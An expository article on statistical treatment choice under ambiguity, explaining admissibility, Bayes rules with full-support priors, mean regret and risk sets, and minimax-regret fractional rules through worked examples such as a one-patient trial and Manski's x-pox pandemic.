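# Admissibility of treatment rules under ambiguity: when Bayes rules are undominated and when regret-based rules are dominated

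## Treatment rules, states and dominance

Statistical decision theory studies how to use data to make choices. In one of its standard problems, a planner, such as a health ministry or a hospital, must choose between two treatments for a population without knowing which works better. The planner usually has data from a trial, and a treatment rule is a policy for acting on those data. A treatment rule is admissible, or undominated, if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Otherwise it is inadmissible, or dominated, and the planner could switch to a rule that does better in some state and worse in none.

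Hardly anyone defends dominated rules, but discarding them usually leaves a large set of rules, each better than the others in some states and worse in the rest. People disagree about how to choose among these. Bayesian statisticians weigh the states by prior probabilities and pick the rule with the best average. Others think the planner has no basis for such probabilities, and prefer the rule whose worst shortfall over all the states is smallest. People also disagree about what "does at least as well" should measure, and the answer determines whether splitting a population between two treatments is wasteful or sensible.

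### The planner's problem

*Admissible Treatment Rules for a Risk-Averse Planner with Experimental Data* (Manski and Tetenov, 2007) considers a simple version of the problem, in which a planner divides a population between a standard treatment and a new one. The population is so large that no single person affects the total. Its members look identical to the planner but may respond differently to treatment, and each treatment either succeeds or fails in each person. The planner knows the standard treatment's success rate, α, from long experience, but does not know the new treatment's success rate, β. If the planner gives the new treatment to a share z of the population, where z can be any number from 0 to 1, the success rate in the whole population is α + (β − α)z.

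Suppose the standard treatment works for half of all patients, so α = 0.5, and the new treatment works for either one patient in ten or nine in ten. A state is one possible truth about how well the treatments work, so this example has two, the bad state (β = 0.1) and the good state (β = 0.9). Realistic problems have many more states, often one for every rate between 0 and 1, but with two we can draw everything on a two-dimensional graph.

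A planner who knew the state would choose a share of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. A planner who knew, say, that new treatments of this kind turn out well 30% of the time could calculate average outcomes. The planner here knows neither the state nor any such frequency, and so faces ambiguity, which means knowing which states are possible without having agreed probabilities for them. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, defines ambiguity slightly more generally, as knowing the available actions but knowing only a set of functions that contains the true objective. He traces the word to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, in which subjects could draw a ball from an urn with a known mix of colours or from one with an unknown mix. Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes had earlier called the same thing "uncertainty".

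Ambiguity can come from too little data or from the wrong kind of data. In the example, a larger trial would settle which of the two states holds. In other problems, even unlimited data of the available kind would not show which treatment is better, a situation econometricians call partial identification. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of the field, credits a 2000 paper by Manski with first separating these two sources of ambiguity.

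Suppose the planner has data from a trial in which one patient takes the new treatment, and it either succeeds or fails. A treatment rule is a function from the data to the share of the population that gets the new treatment, so here a rule consists of two numbers, the share to treat after a failure and the share to treat after a success. Four rules use only the shares 0 and 1: never use the new treatment, always use it, use it for everyone after a success and no one after a failure, or do the reverse. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, call these singleton rules, because everyone gets the same treatment after any given trial result. A fractional rule splits the population between the treatments in fixed shares for some data. "Treat half the population whatever the trial shows" and "treat no one after a failure and 60% after a success" are both fractional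 rules.

### Expected welfare and dominance

To compare rules, the planner needs a score for each rule in each state. Here, welfare is the success rate in the population. Because the trial result depends partly on chance, a rule's welfare in a given state can vary from sample to sample. The usual score is therefore expected welfare, which is the rule's average welfare in that state over repeated samples.

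Under the rule "treat after a success", the trial patient in the good state recovers with probability 0.9, in which case everyone gets the new treatment and welfare is 0.9. Otherwise everyone gets the standard treatment and welfare is 0.5. Expected welfare is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. In the bad state, the trial patient recovers with probability 0.1, which leads the planner to choose the worse treatment, and expected welfare is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46.

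"Always treat half" yields 0.3 in the bad state, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.7 in the good state. "Treat after a success" does better in both states, so it dominates "always treat half". "Never treat" yields 0.5 in each state. "Treat after a success" is far better than "never treat" in the good state and slightly worse in the bad one, so neither dominates the other.

The definition goes back to Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called one rule "uniformly better" than another if its average loss is no higher under any distribution that might have generated the data and lower under at least one. He called a rule admissible if no other rule is uniformly better. In one of his examples, an experimenter uses either the mean or the median of nine measurements to judge whether an unknown average is below zero. When the true average is close to zero, Wald counts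 neither answer as an error, so the two methods tie. Everywhere else an error is less likely with the mean, so using the median is inadmissible.

Wald had been working towards this since 1939. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he treated a statistical problem as a choice of what to do, with losses for mistakes, while earlier statisticians had mostly treated it as a question of what to believe. Part of the motivation was practical. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that the tests for comparing ways of firing shells used far too many shells, and Wald responded with a method that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

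The resulting procedure has three steps. The planner lists the possible states, eliminates the inadmissible rules, and uses some criterion to choose among the rest. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, still recommends much the same procedure for clinical decisions. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, observe that researchers commonly skip the second step, because finding all the admissible rules is often hard, and apply their criterion to every feasible rule. It then matters whether the criterion can select a dominated rule.

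### Regret

Much of the modern work on treatment choice scores rules by regret instead of welfare. Regret in a given state is the welfare of the best treatment minus the welfare the planner obtained. Mean regret is regret averaged over repeated samples of data in that state. In the example, the new treatment is 0.4 worse than the standard one in the bad state and 0.4 better in the good state, so mean regret in either state is 0.4 times the average share of the population given the wrong treatment. For singleton rules, mean regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment times the welfare lost by doing so, a formula that Manski proved in 2007 and that reappears in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

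| Rule | Share treated after failure, after success | Expected welfare (bad state, good state) | Mean regret (bad state, good state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.4 |
| Always treat | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0 |
| Treat after a success | 0, 1 | 0.46, 0.86 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Treat after a failure | 1, 0 | 0.14, 0.54 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| Always treat half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.2 |

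Leonard Savage brought regret into the subject in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), his review of Wald's book. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), he calls the quantity "loss" and complains that "regret" is "charged with emotion". Wald had told him that the idea was Savage's own, but Savage thought that Wald's typical problems, in which the best available act in each state has zero loss, already contained it.

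Savage wanted to judge rules by regret because worst-case reasoning about welfare can make data useless. In the example, "never treat" guarantees a welfare of 0.5, while any rule that ever uses the new treatment falls below 0.5 in the bad state, if only slightly. A planner who looks only at the lowest possible expected welfare must therefore refuse the new treatment whatever the trial shows. The same would be true after a trial on ten thousand patients, unless some result of that trial were impossible in the bad state. Savage thought this absurd, and compared it to throwing away a ladder that might be defective no matter how many tests it had passed. The largest mean regret is 0.4 for "never treat" and 0.04 for "treat after a success", so under this criterion the trial does change the decision.

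It would be natural to expect a planner who scores rules by regret to end up with a different list of dominated rules as well. That does not happen. Write W(s, z) for the expected welfare of rule z in state s, and W*(s) for the welfare of the best treatment in that state. Mean regret is R(s, z) = W*(s) − W(s, z). Then for any two rules z and z′:

R(s, z′) − R(s, z) = W(s, z) − W(s, z′), because W*(s) cancels.

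Rule z′ has lower mean regret than z in a state exactly when it has higher expected welfare there, so z′ dominates z in mean regret exactly when it dominates z in expected welfare.

The argument works because regret subtracts a number that depends on the state and not on the rule, so it shifts the scores of all rules in a state equally and preserves comparisons within that state. Comparisons across states do change, and worst-case criteria depend on those, which is why Savage's planner and the welfare-guarding planner choose differently. The cancellation also requires averaging regret without transforming it first. Squaring regret before averaging prevents the cancellation and affects which rules are dominated.

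### The risk set

With two states, each rule can be plotted as a point, with its mean regret in the bad state on the horizontal axis and its mean regret in the good state on the vertical axis. A planner who always knew the state would have zero regret in both and so would be at the origin. The risk set is the set of points for all the rules. One rule dominates another if its mean regret is no higher in either state and lower in at least one, so its point lies to the left of the other, below it, or both.

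If the planner treats a share a after a failure and a share b after a success, mean regret is 0.36a + 0.04b in the bad state and 0.4 − 0.04a − 0.36b in the good state. The coefficients come from the trial's error rates. In the bad state, failures are nine times as common as successes, so treating a given share after a failure adds nine times as much to mean regret as treating the same share after a success. In the good state, successes are nine times as common as failures, so treating a given share after a success reduces mean regret nine times as much.

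As a and b run from 0 to 1, the points fill a diamond. Its left corner is "never treat" at (0, 0.4), and its right corner is "always treat" at (0.4, 0). The corner nearest the origin is "treat after a success" at (0.04, 0.04), and the corner furthest from it is "treat after a failure" at (0.36, 0.36). "Always treat half" is at the centre.

The undominated rules are the two edges that meet at "treat after a success". Rules on these edges treat no one after a failure or everyone after a success. Any other rule treats some people after a failure and fewer than everyone after a success. If the planner lowers the first share by one percentage point and raises the second by one, mean regret in the bad state falls by 0.0036 from the first change and rises by 0.0004 from the second, a net fall of 0.0032. Mean regret in the good state falls by the same net amount. The adjusted rule is better in both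 states, so it dominates the original.

The rules on the edges are undominated for the opposite reason. On the edge that ends at "never treat", the planner treats no one after a failure and some share after a success. A rival rule that treats even a small share a after a failure must cut its share after a success by at least 9a to avoid doing worse in the bad state. In the good state, treating the extra share after a failure lowers regret by 0.04a, but the cut after a success raises it by at least 3.24a. A rival that treats no one after a failure and changes only the share after a success lowers regret in one state and raises it in the other. On the other edge, where the planner treats everyone after a success and some people after a failure, the same argument applies with the states exchanged.

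Manski and Tetenov derived this list in 2007 for any one-subject trial in which success rates of exactly 0 and 1 are impossible, regardless of the number of states. The list is the one-subject case of a general theorem about threshold rules, which give everyone the new treatment when the trial result exceeds a cut-off and no one when it falls below the cut-off.

"Always treat half" is dominated, as is every rule that treats the same interior share whatever the trial shows. These rules lie on the straight line from "never treat" to "always treat", which crosses the middle of the diamond. Without a trial, that line is the whole risk set, and no share dominates another because changing the share lowers risk in one state and raises it in the other. A trial with a single patient is enough to make every interior share dominated, because the planner can then adjust the share to the evidence.

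"Treat after a failure" responds to the evidence the wrong way round. "Always treat half" dominates it, but "never treat" and "always treat" do not, since each is worse in one of the states (0.4 against 0.36). "Never treat" is itself undominated, although it ignores the trial and, compared with "treat after a success", does 0.36 worse in the good state and only 0.04 better in the bad one. A planner can therefore choose an admissible rule even while weighting the two states very unequally.

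### Splitting the population and tossing a coin

A second option between treating everyone and treating no one is a coin-flip rule. Unlike a fractional rule, it gives the whole population the same treatment, which the planner chooses by tossing a coin. Savage credits Wald with observing that such options are always available. For example, a reader torn between two detective stories in a library can toss a coin, which adds a third act to the original two. The theory needs no new definitions to cover coin-flip rules, since the planner can count the result of the toss as data that carry no information about the treatments.

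Fractional and randomized rules are easy to confuse because a planner may use a random device to carry out a fractional rule. Tossing a fair coin for each person in a very large population assigns about half of the population to each treatment. A single toss for the whole population assigns everyone to the same treatment, but nobody knows in advance which one.

In the bad state, splitting the population in half always gives a welfare of 0.3 and a regret of 0.2. The coin flip gives a welfare of either 0.5 or 0.1 and a regret of either 0 or 0.4, so its mean regret is also 0.2. The two rules also have equal mean regret in the good state, and the same is true for other proportions, provided the coin picks the new treatment with probability equal to the share that the fractional rule assigns to it. The two kinds of rule are therefore at the same point of the risk set and cannot be ranked by mean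 regret or expected welfare. A planner who cares about the difference between a certain 0.3 and an even gamble on 0.5 or 0.1 needs a measure that depends on spread, such as mean square regret.

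## The Bayesian position: a prior that covers every state protects a rule from dominance

Comparing mean regret state by state cannot rank the undominated rules on the two edges of the diamond. Bayesians rank them with a prior, the probabilities that the planner assigns to the states before seeing the data. Each rule's score is the average of its mean regret across states, weighted by these probabilities, and a Bayes rule is a rule with the lowest score.

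Bayesians think a planner can state a prior even under ambiguity. On their view a probability expresses a judgement, and a person can judge how likely a treatment is to work without knowing past frequencies. They also point out that a Bayesian planner can skip the search for admissible rules, because the rule with the best average under the prior cannot be dominated if the prior gives some probability to every state.

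*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between guilt and shame to explain why dominance should matter to a planner. Guilt comes from breaking a rule imposed from outside, while shame comes from recognizing that one has fallen below one's own standard. A planner who uses a dominated rule has reason for shame because the rule fails by the measure of loss that the planner chose.

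### Why the best average cannot be dominated

Suppose there are finitely many states, and let π(s) be the prior probability of state s, with π(s) > 0 for every state. The score of a rule z is

r(z) = Σ π(s) R(s, z), summed over all the states.

Let z be a rule with the lowest possible score, and suppose that another rule z′ dominates it. Then R(s, z′) ≤ R(s, z) in every state s, and R(t, z′) < R(t, z) in at least one state t. Multiplying each inequality by π(s) and adding them up gives r(z′) < r(z), which is strict because π(t) is positive. But z has the lowest possible score, so no such z′ exists.

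The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give much the same proof. The proof uses the positive prior only in state t. If π(t) were zero, the advantage of z′ in that state would drop out of the sum, and the two scores could be equal.

The proof does not depend on what the probabilities mean. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, define the average for any prior "irrespective of the interpretation". A planner who thinks it meaningless to assign a probability to a success rate can therefore treat the numbers π(s) only as weights and still get an undominated rule. This answers the objection that a Bayesian planner claims knowledge nobody has. The guarantee requires only that the weights be positive. In the running example, a planner who gives the good state one chance in a million will choose "never treat", and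 no rule dominates that choice, even if the weights are unreasonable.

The guarantee also covers only the rules that the planner compared. Suppose a planner with even odds on the two states considers only "never treat", "always treat" and "always treat half". All three have a score of 0.2, so "always treat half" is a best choice among them, and neither of the others dominates it. However, "treat after a success", which the planner did not consider, dominates "always treat half".

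### The example with a prior

Let p be the prior probability of the good state, and let a and b again be the shares treated after a failure and after a success. Weighting mean regret in the bad and good states by 1 − p and p gives

r = 0.4p + (0.36 − 0.4p)a + (0.04 − 0.4p)b.

The planner can choose each share separately from the sign of its coefficient. Raising b lowers the score if p is above 0.1, and raising a lowers it if p is above 0.9. The Bayes rule is therefore "never treat" for p below 0.1, "treat after a success" for p between 0.1 and 0.9, and "always treat" for p above 0.9. At p = 0.3, for example, "treat after a success" scores 0.04, against 0.12 for "never treat" and 0.28 for "always treat".

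Bayes' theorem gives the same cut-offs. A success is nine times as likely in the good state as in the bad one, so it raises the probability of the good state from 0.1 to 0.5, and a failure lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. The new treatment gains as much in the good state as it loses in the bad one, so the planner is indifferent at 0.5. In general, a Bayesian planner can wait for the trial result, update the prior and choose the treatment with the better expected outcome, without comparing whole rules in advance. Together, the choices for each possible result form a Bayes rule, as long as some rule has a finite average loss.

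Any prior that puts the chance of the good state between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to the same rule, which helps the Bayesian case. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 80% disagree sharply about the new treatment but would still adopt the same rule. The choice of prior matters here only when someone is fairly sure of the state before the trial.

The theorem also has a geometric form. Write x for mean regret in the bad state and y for mean regret in the good state. Rules with a given score r lie on the line (1 − p)x + py = r, whose slope is −(1 − p)/p. Lower scores correspond to parallel lines closer to the origin, and the Bayes rules are the points of the diamond on the lowest line that meets it. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, also interpret a prior as a ranking of rules by a linear function on the risk set.

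If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the line has a negative slope, so any rule that dominated the Bayes rule would lie on the origin's side of the line, where there are no rules. When p = 1/2, for instance, the line is x + y = 0.08, and it touches the diamond only at the corner (0.04, 0.04).

At p = 0.1 the slope is −9, the same as the slope of the edge between "never treat" and "treat after a success", so the line lies along that edge and every rule on it is Bayes. At p = 0.9 the slope is −1/9 and the line lies along the other edge. Both of these priors cover both states, so the theorem shows at once that every rule on the two edges is undominated, which took a separate argument about rival shares without it. (Whether every undominated rule is Bayes for some prior, in general, is a separate question.)

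### A prior that leaves out a state

With p = 0, the planner is certain of the bad state and the line is vertical. Moving down the line lowers mean regret in the good state without changing the score, so a Bayes rule could be dominated by a rule directly below it. This does not happen in the running example, because "never treat" is the diamond's only leftmost point.

Suppose the success rate in the bad state is 0 instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged. The new treatment then never works in the bad state and is 0.5 worse than the standard one. The trial cannot produce a success in that state, so b, the share that the planner would treat after a success, does not affect regret there. Mean regret is 0.5a in the bad state and, as before, 0.4 − 0.04a − 0.36b in the good state.

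A planner who is certain of the bad state minimizes 0.5a, which means treating no one after a failure. Every choice of b then gives a score of zero, so "never treat" and "treat after a success" are both Bayes rules. Both have zero mean regret in the bad state, but in the good state "never treat" has mean regret of 0.4 and "treat after a success" has 0.04. "Never treat" is therefore a dominated Bayes rule. On the graph, the left side of the risk set has become a vertical segment from (0, 0.4) down to (0, 0.04). The planner's line lies along the whole segment, but only the lowest point is undominated.

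The planner gave a success a probability of zero and so has no view about what to do if one occurs. Applying Bayes' theorem would then mean dividing zero by zero. Giving the good state any positive probability p removes the problem. The coefficient on b becomes −0.36p, which is negative however small p is, so even a planner who gives the good state one chance in a million will treat everyone after a success. This is sensible because a success in the altered example proves that the state is good.

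The example shows why Manski and Tetenov excluded success rates of exactly 0 and 1 when they listed the undominated rules in 2007. "Never treat" is on their list. It is undominated when the lowest possible rate is 0.1, but dominated when the only possible rates are 0 and 0.9. Similarly, if the success rate in the good state were exactly 1, a failure would prove that the state was bad, and "treat after a success" would dominate "always treat". The exclusion is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the planner also allows for low rates just above 0, treating people after a success does worse than never treating in some of those states, and "never treat" is undominated again.

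A prior that leaves out states still gives a weaker kind of protection. Duanmu and Roy prove that, whatever the prior, no rival can beat a Bayes rule by some fixed margin in every state, because such a rival would have a better average under any set of weights. The altered example is consistent with this result, because "treat after a success" only ties with "never treat" in the bad state.

Many Bayesians would say that the certain planner made a mistake before any question of dominance arose. Lindley suggests in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that probabilities of zero are, in a sense, unreasonable. He named the advice to avoid them "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. *Musicians, Drunks and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) illustrates the point with a drunk who claims to predict coin tosses. An observer who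 starts out certain that this is impossible will still be certain after ten correct calls out of ten, and after any further number.

Cromwell's rule is hard to follow in practice. A planner who lists two states gives zero probability to every other success rate, including all those between 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem then guarantees only that no rival dominates the treatment rule across the two listed states. A Bayesian can respond by listing more states, which leads naturally to a prior over every rate from 0 to 1.

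### Unique Bayes rules

A rule is also undominated if it is the only Bayes rule under some prior, not counting rules with the same mean regret in every state. Suppose that z has the lowest score under some prior, that this score is finite, and that every rule with different mean regret in some state has a strictly higher score. If z′ dominated z, its score would be no higher than that of z, even though its mean regret would differ in at least one state, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works even if the prior gives some states no probability.

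This explains why "never treat" was undominated in the original example even though the prior put all its weight on the bad state. With a success rate of 0.1 in that state, treating anyone after any result adds to regret there, so "never treat" is the only Bayes rule for that prior. Changing the rate to 0 created a tie, and one of the tied rules was worse in the state with zero prior probability.

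According to the lecture notes, when the planner must estimate a number and loses the square of the error, the Bayes rule is unique if the average loss is finite and every set of results with zero probability under the prior also has zero probability in each state. The altered example violates this condition because a success has zero probability under the prior but a probability of 0.9 in the good state. For treatment choice, Manski and Tetenov prove uniqueness when welfare rises with the success rate at a strictly diminishing pace and the planner is still uncertain about the success rate after seeing the data. Such a planner's Bayes rule may also split the population between treatments.

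### Infinitely many states

If the new treatment's success rate could be any number from 0 to 1, no prior can give every rate positive probability, because there are uncountably many. A flat prior, for example, gives each single rate zero probability. A rule that did better than the Bayes rule at exactly one rate and tied at all the others would then have the same average, and the proof would fail at the step that needs π(t) to be positive.

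Polson and Zantedeschi repair the proof with two conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every open interval of rates, and the mean loss of every rule must change continuously with the rate. They also assume that the range of states is compact, which the interval from 0 to 1 is, and that the average loss is finite. Suppose a rival is never worse than the Bayes rule and is better at one rate. By continuity it is also better at all nearby rates, and these form an interval to which the prior gives positive probability. The rival therefore has a lower average loss, which contradicts the assumption that the original rule was Bayes.

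The planner's problem meets the continuity condition because mean regret has no jumps. In a trial with a fixed number of patients, the average share of people given the wrong treatment is a polynomial in the new treatment's success rate on either side of α, and the gap between the two treatments' success rates shrinks to zero at α.

In the earlier one-patient trial, with α = 0.5 and a flat prior over all rates from 0 to 1, the planner's expected rate for the new treatment is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The Bayes rule is therefore "treat after a success", with an average regret of about 0.042, against 0.125 for either "never treat" or "always treat". No rule dominates it, although the states include the rates 0 and 1, which caused a problem when they were the only two states.

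### Improper priors

The average effect of a drug on blood pressure has no natural limits like 0 and 1. A statistician who wants to favour no value over any other might give equal weight to every number on the line, but those weights add up to infinity, so they form an improper prior rather than a probability distribution. Statisticians widely use improper priors because Bayes' theorem often turns them into ordinary probability distributions once there are data.

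The protection against dominance can fail under an improper prior, because the proof requires one average to be strictly smaller than another and both can be infinite.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, give an example that they trace to Stone and Dawid in 1972. A statistician uses one observation x from a bell curve with variance 1 to estimate its unknown mean θ, with squared error as the loss. If the prior weight on θ is proportional to e^(aθ), the best estimate under this prior is x + a, the mean of the updated distribution for θ. The mean squared error of x + a is 1 + a² for every θ. The estimate x has a mean squared error of 1, so it dominates x + a unless a is zero.

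Setting a to zero gives the flat prior and the estimate x, which is undominated. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that this stops being true when the statistician estimates three or more means at once and adds up the squared errors. The flat prior still gives the ordinary sample means, but an estimator that Stein later published with Willard James has a lower total error on average, whatever the true means are. It shrinks all the sample means towards zero, by a larger proportion when they are close to zero. If all k true means are zero, its expected total error is 2/k of the ordinary one, which is two thirds for three means and a fifth for ten. The advantage gets smaller as the true means move away from zero.

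The number of means matters because it affects how closely proper priors can approximate the flat one. With a single mean and a normal prior centred on zero with a large standard deviation τ, the average error of the sample mean exceeds the lowest possible average by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/τ². If another rule dominated the sample mean, it would have lower error over a whole interval of true values, and the prior probability of that interval shrinks only as 1/τ. For a large enough τ, that rule's average error would therefore fall below the lowest possible average, which is a contradiction. With k means, the probability of the corresponding region shrinks as 1/τᵏ. For three or more means this is faster than 1/τ², so the argument no longer produces a contradiction.

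Only some improper priors therefore protect a rule from dominance. *A sharp boundary for SURE-based admissibility for the Normal means problem* (2016) credits Brown (1971) with sufficient conditions for telling which ones do in this problem.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié deny that x + a is dominated because its prior is improper. They multiply the prior weight e^(aθ) by e^(−θ²/2), which gives a proper normal prior covering the whole line, and multiply the squared error by e^(θ²/2) to compensate. The two changes cancel, so x + a still minimizes expected loss given the data, and x still dominates it. This doesn't contradict the full-support theorem, which requires a finite average loss, because the average loss of x + a is infinite under the new prior and loss.

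In the planner's problem, welfare is a success rate, so regret cannot exceed 1. Average regret is therefore finite under every proper prior, and this last difficulty cannot arise.

### Changing the loss

A Bayes rule is protected from dominance only under the loss that the planner averaged. Polson and Zantedeschi use a simple forecasting problem to show how much the choice of loss can matter. After n trials of a treatment, a forecaster must state the probability that the next patient will recover, and an obvious forecast is the share of successes so far. Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If all n trials fail, the forecast is 0, and the loss is infinite if the next patient recovers. This can happen at any success rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the forecast's mean loss is infinite at every such rate.

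Adding half a success and half a failure to the count fixes the problem. After one patient, the forecasts become 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 0 and 1. The adjusted forecast is the Bayes rule for a prior that covers every rate. Its mean loss is always finite, and it dominates the plain share of successes.

If the loss is the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate, the conclusion reverses. The lecture notes show that the plain share is then the Bayes rule for a flat prior. It is the only Bayes rule for that prior, and its average loss is finite, so no forecast dominates it.

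Dividing by θ(1 − θ) does not affect dominance, because it multiplies every forecast's loss at a given rate by the same positive number. The plain share is therefore undominated under ordinary squared error too. A planner can reweight the states in the same way. One who gives the two states even odds but counts regret in the bad state ten times as heavily will choose as if the good state had a probability of 1/11. That is below 0.1, so the choice is "never treat", which is undominated with or without the extra weight. An observer who sees only the planner's rule therefore cannot tell a pessimistic prior from a strong aversion to harm.

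Squaring regret before averaging it changes which rules are undominated. When the planner averages regret itself, "treat after a success" is the Bayes rule for every p between 0.1 and 0.9, but some fractional rules dominate it when the planner uses mean square regret.

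## The minimax-regret position: splitting the population without a prior, and when the result is dominated

A prior that gives every state some weight keeps a planner from choosing a dominated rule, but it also determines which undominated rule the planner chooses. In the running example, the choice of prior matters most before any trial. An official who puts the chance of the good state at 49% would give the new treatment to no one, and a colleague who puts it at 51% would give it to everyone. Neither choice is dominated, so the full-support theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

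Manski accepts that a Bayesian decision may be compelling when the prior is credible, but thinks planners often have no credible prior. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), statisticians have argued for decades about priors for randomized trials. Some offer default priors for planners who cannot state their own, but they disagree about which default to use, and the choice affects the decision. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, add that a Bayes rule may perform poorly when its prior is wrong.

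Savage's minimax-regret criterion requires only the list of states. The planner finds each rule's largest mean regret over the states and picks the rule for which it is smallest. Manski has been the criterion's main advocate in treatment choice.

### Regret against the worst outcome

Wald had already suggested choosing without a prior by guarding against the worst case. Applied to welfare, this is the maximin criterion, under which the planner picks the rule whose lowest expected welfare is highest. Manski (2005) points out in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* that if the standard treatment has a known success rate and the new treatment is worse in even one state, a maximin planner gives everyone the standard treatment.

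A maximin planner ignores the size of the possible gain, and would refuse a drug that might cure everyone if it might also do slightly worse than the standard treatment. Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" and objected that it can make trial data useless. When the planner knows neither treatment's success rate and both rates might be zero, every rule has the same worst case, so the criterion gives no guidance.

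Regret avoids both problems because it compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same state. If both treatments always fail in some state, every rule has zero regret there, since no choice would have helped. A rule with small maximum regret performs close to the best choice in every state. Its maximum regret is the most the planner can lose, on average, by not knowing the true state.

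Manski also makes the political argument that groups who disagree about probabilities can still agree on a minimax-regret rule, provided they agree on which states are possible.

### The x-pox example

Manski illustrates the choice between criteria with an invented pandemic, x-pox. There are two treatments, a and b, and two hypotheses about the virus. If hypothesis A is right, everyone who receives treatment a survives and everyone else dies. If hypothesis B is right, the same is true of treatment b. Experts agree that A has probability 0.3 and B has probability 0.7, and there is no time for a trial.

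Let z be the share of the population that receives treatment b. The survival rate is z under hypothesis B and 1 − z under hypothesis A. A Bayesian who puts probability 0.7 on B and measures welfare by the survival rate maximizes 0.7z + 0.3(1 − z). This expression rises with z, so the Bayesian gives everyone b, with a 30% chance that nobody survives.

A Bayesian planner who measures welfare by the logarithm of the survival rate maximizes 0.7 log z + 0.3 log(1 − z). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/z = 0.3/(1 − z), so z = 0.7. The logarithm falls without limit as survival approaches zero, so this planner never gives everyone the same treatment.

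If welfare is measured by the survival rate, regret is z if A is right and 1 − z if B is right. A planner who uses minimax regret chooses z = 0.5, which minimizes the larger of the two. Half the population then survives whichever hypothesis is true.

For the Bayesian, an even split lowers the expected survival rate from 70% to 50%. The minimax-regret planner would still choose an even split if the experts gave B a probability of 0.99. That would be a strange way to use good information, but the criterion is meant for a planner who has no such probabilities. In x-pox as Manski states it, the planner has them, so there is a case for an even split only if the experts' consensus is missing.

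No share dominates another here, just as in the running example without a trial, so we cannot use dominance to choose among these answers. Even giving everyone treatment a, which the experts think is probably useless, is undominated. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that avoiding dominated actions is the only advice for choice without probabilities that everyone should accept. On this view, the minimax-regret planner's choice is reasonable, but the planner cannot claim it is the only rational one.

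A maximin planner also splits the x-pox population in half. The best achievable survival rate is 1 under either hypothesis, so regret is 1 minus the survival rate. Minimizing the largest regret is therefore the same as maximizing the lowest survival rate. The two criteria differ when the best achievable welfare varies between states, as it does in a choice between a standard treatment and a new one.

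### Why a planner might treat identical people differently

No single patient can split the risk of x-pox, because each person receives one treatment and lives or dies. If patients chose for themselves on the experts' probabilities, all of them would choose b, and with probability 0.3 everyone would die. A planner can spread the risk by giving some people a and others b. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes this as balancing two errors, giving people a when b is better and giving them b when a is better. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large error, while a split guarantees some error but limits its size whichever treatment is better.

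One objection to splitting is that it treats identical people unequally, which in x-pox is fatal for some of them. Manski replies that equal treatment can mean an equal chance of each treatment. Democracies accept this for jury service, and the United States accepted it for the Vietnam draft lottery. Medical ethics permits randomized trials when nobody knows which treatment is better, which is also the planner's situation. Manski leaves open whether the public would accept the same reasoning outside trials. A split may also be easier to agree on politically, because rival groups can bargain over a share but not over an all-or-nothing choice.

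The minimax-regret argument for splitting the population holds even if the planner learns nothing from the results. If the planner will face the same choice again, a split also produces evidence for that later choice, which is a separate reason to split.

### The share without data

Consider the standard treatment again, with known success rate α, and a new treatment whose rate is β₀ in the bad state and β₁ in the good state, where β₀ < α < β₁. If a share z receives the new treatment, regret is (α − β₀)z in the bad state and (β₁ − α)(1 − z) in the good state. Regret rises with z in the bad state and falls with z in the good one. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, which gives

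z = (β₁ − α) / (β₁ − β₀).

The share of the population given the new treatment is the possible gain from it divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. In the running example this is 0.4/0.8, so the planner gives the new treatment to half the population and has regret of 0.2 in each state. If the standard treatment worked for 70% of patients instead of 50%, the possible gain would be 0.2 and the possible loss 0.6. The planner would then give the new treatment to a quarter of the population, with regret of 0.15 in each state. A maximin planner would give it to no one in either case.

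The same reasoning works for any number of states. Let Mₐ be the largest loss from giving everyone b when a is better, and M_b the largest loss from giving everyone a when b is better. If a share z of the population gets b, the largest regret is the larger of Mₐz and M_b(1 − z). It is smallest at z = M_b/(Mₐ + M_b), where it equals MₐM_b/(Mₐ + M_b). *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) compares this with a planner who must give everyone the same treatment. That planner's largest regret is the smaller of Mₐ and M_b, which is always higher than the regret from the best split. In the running example it is 0.4, twice the regret from the even split.

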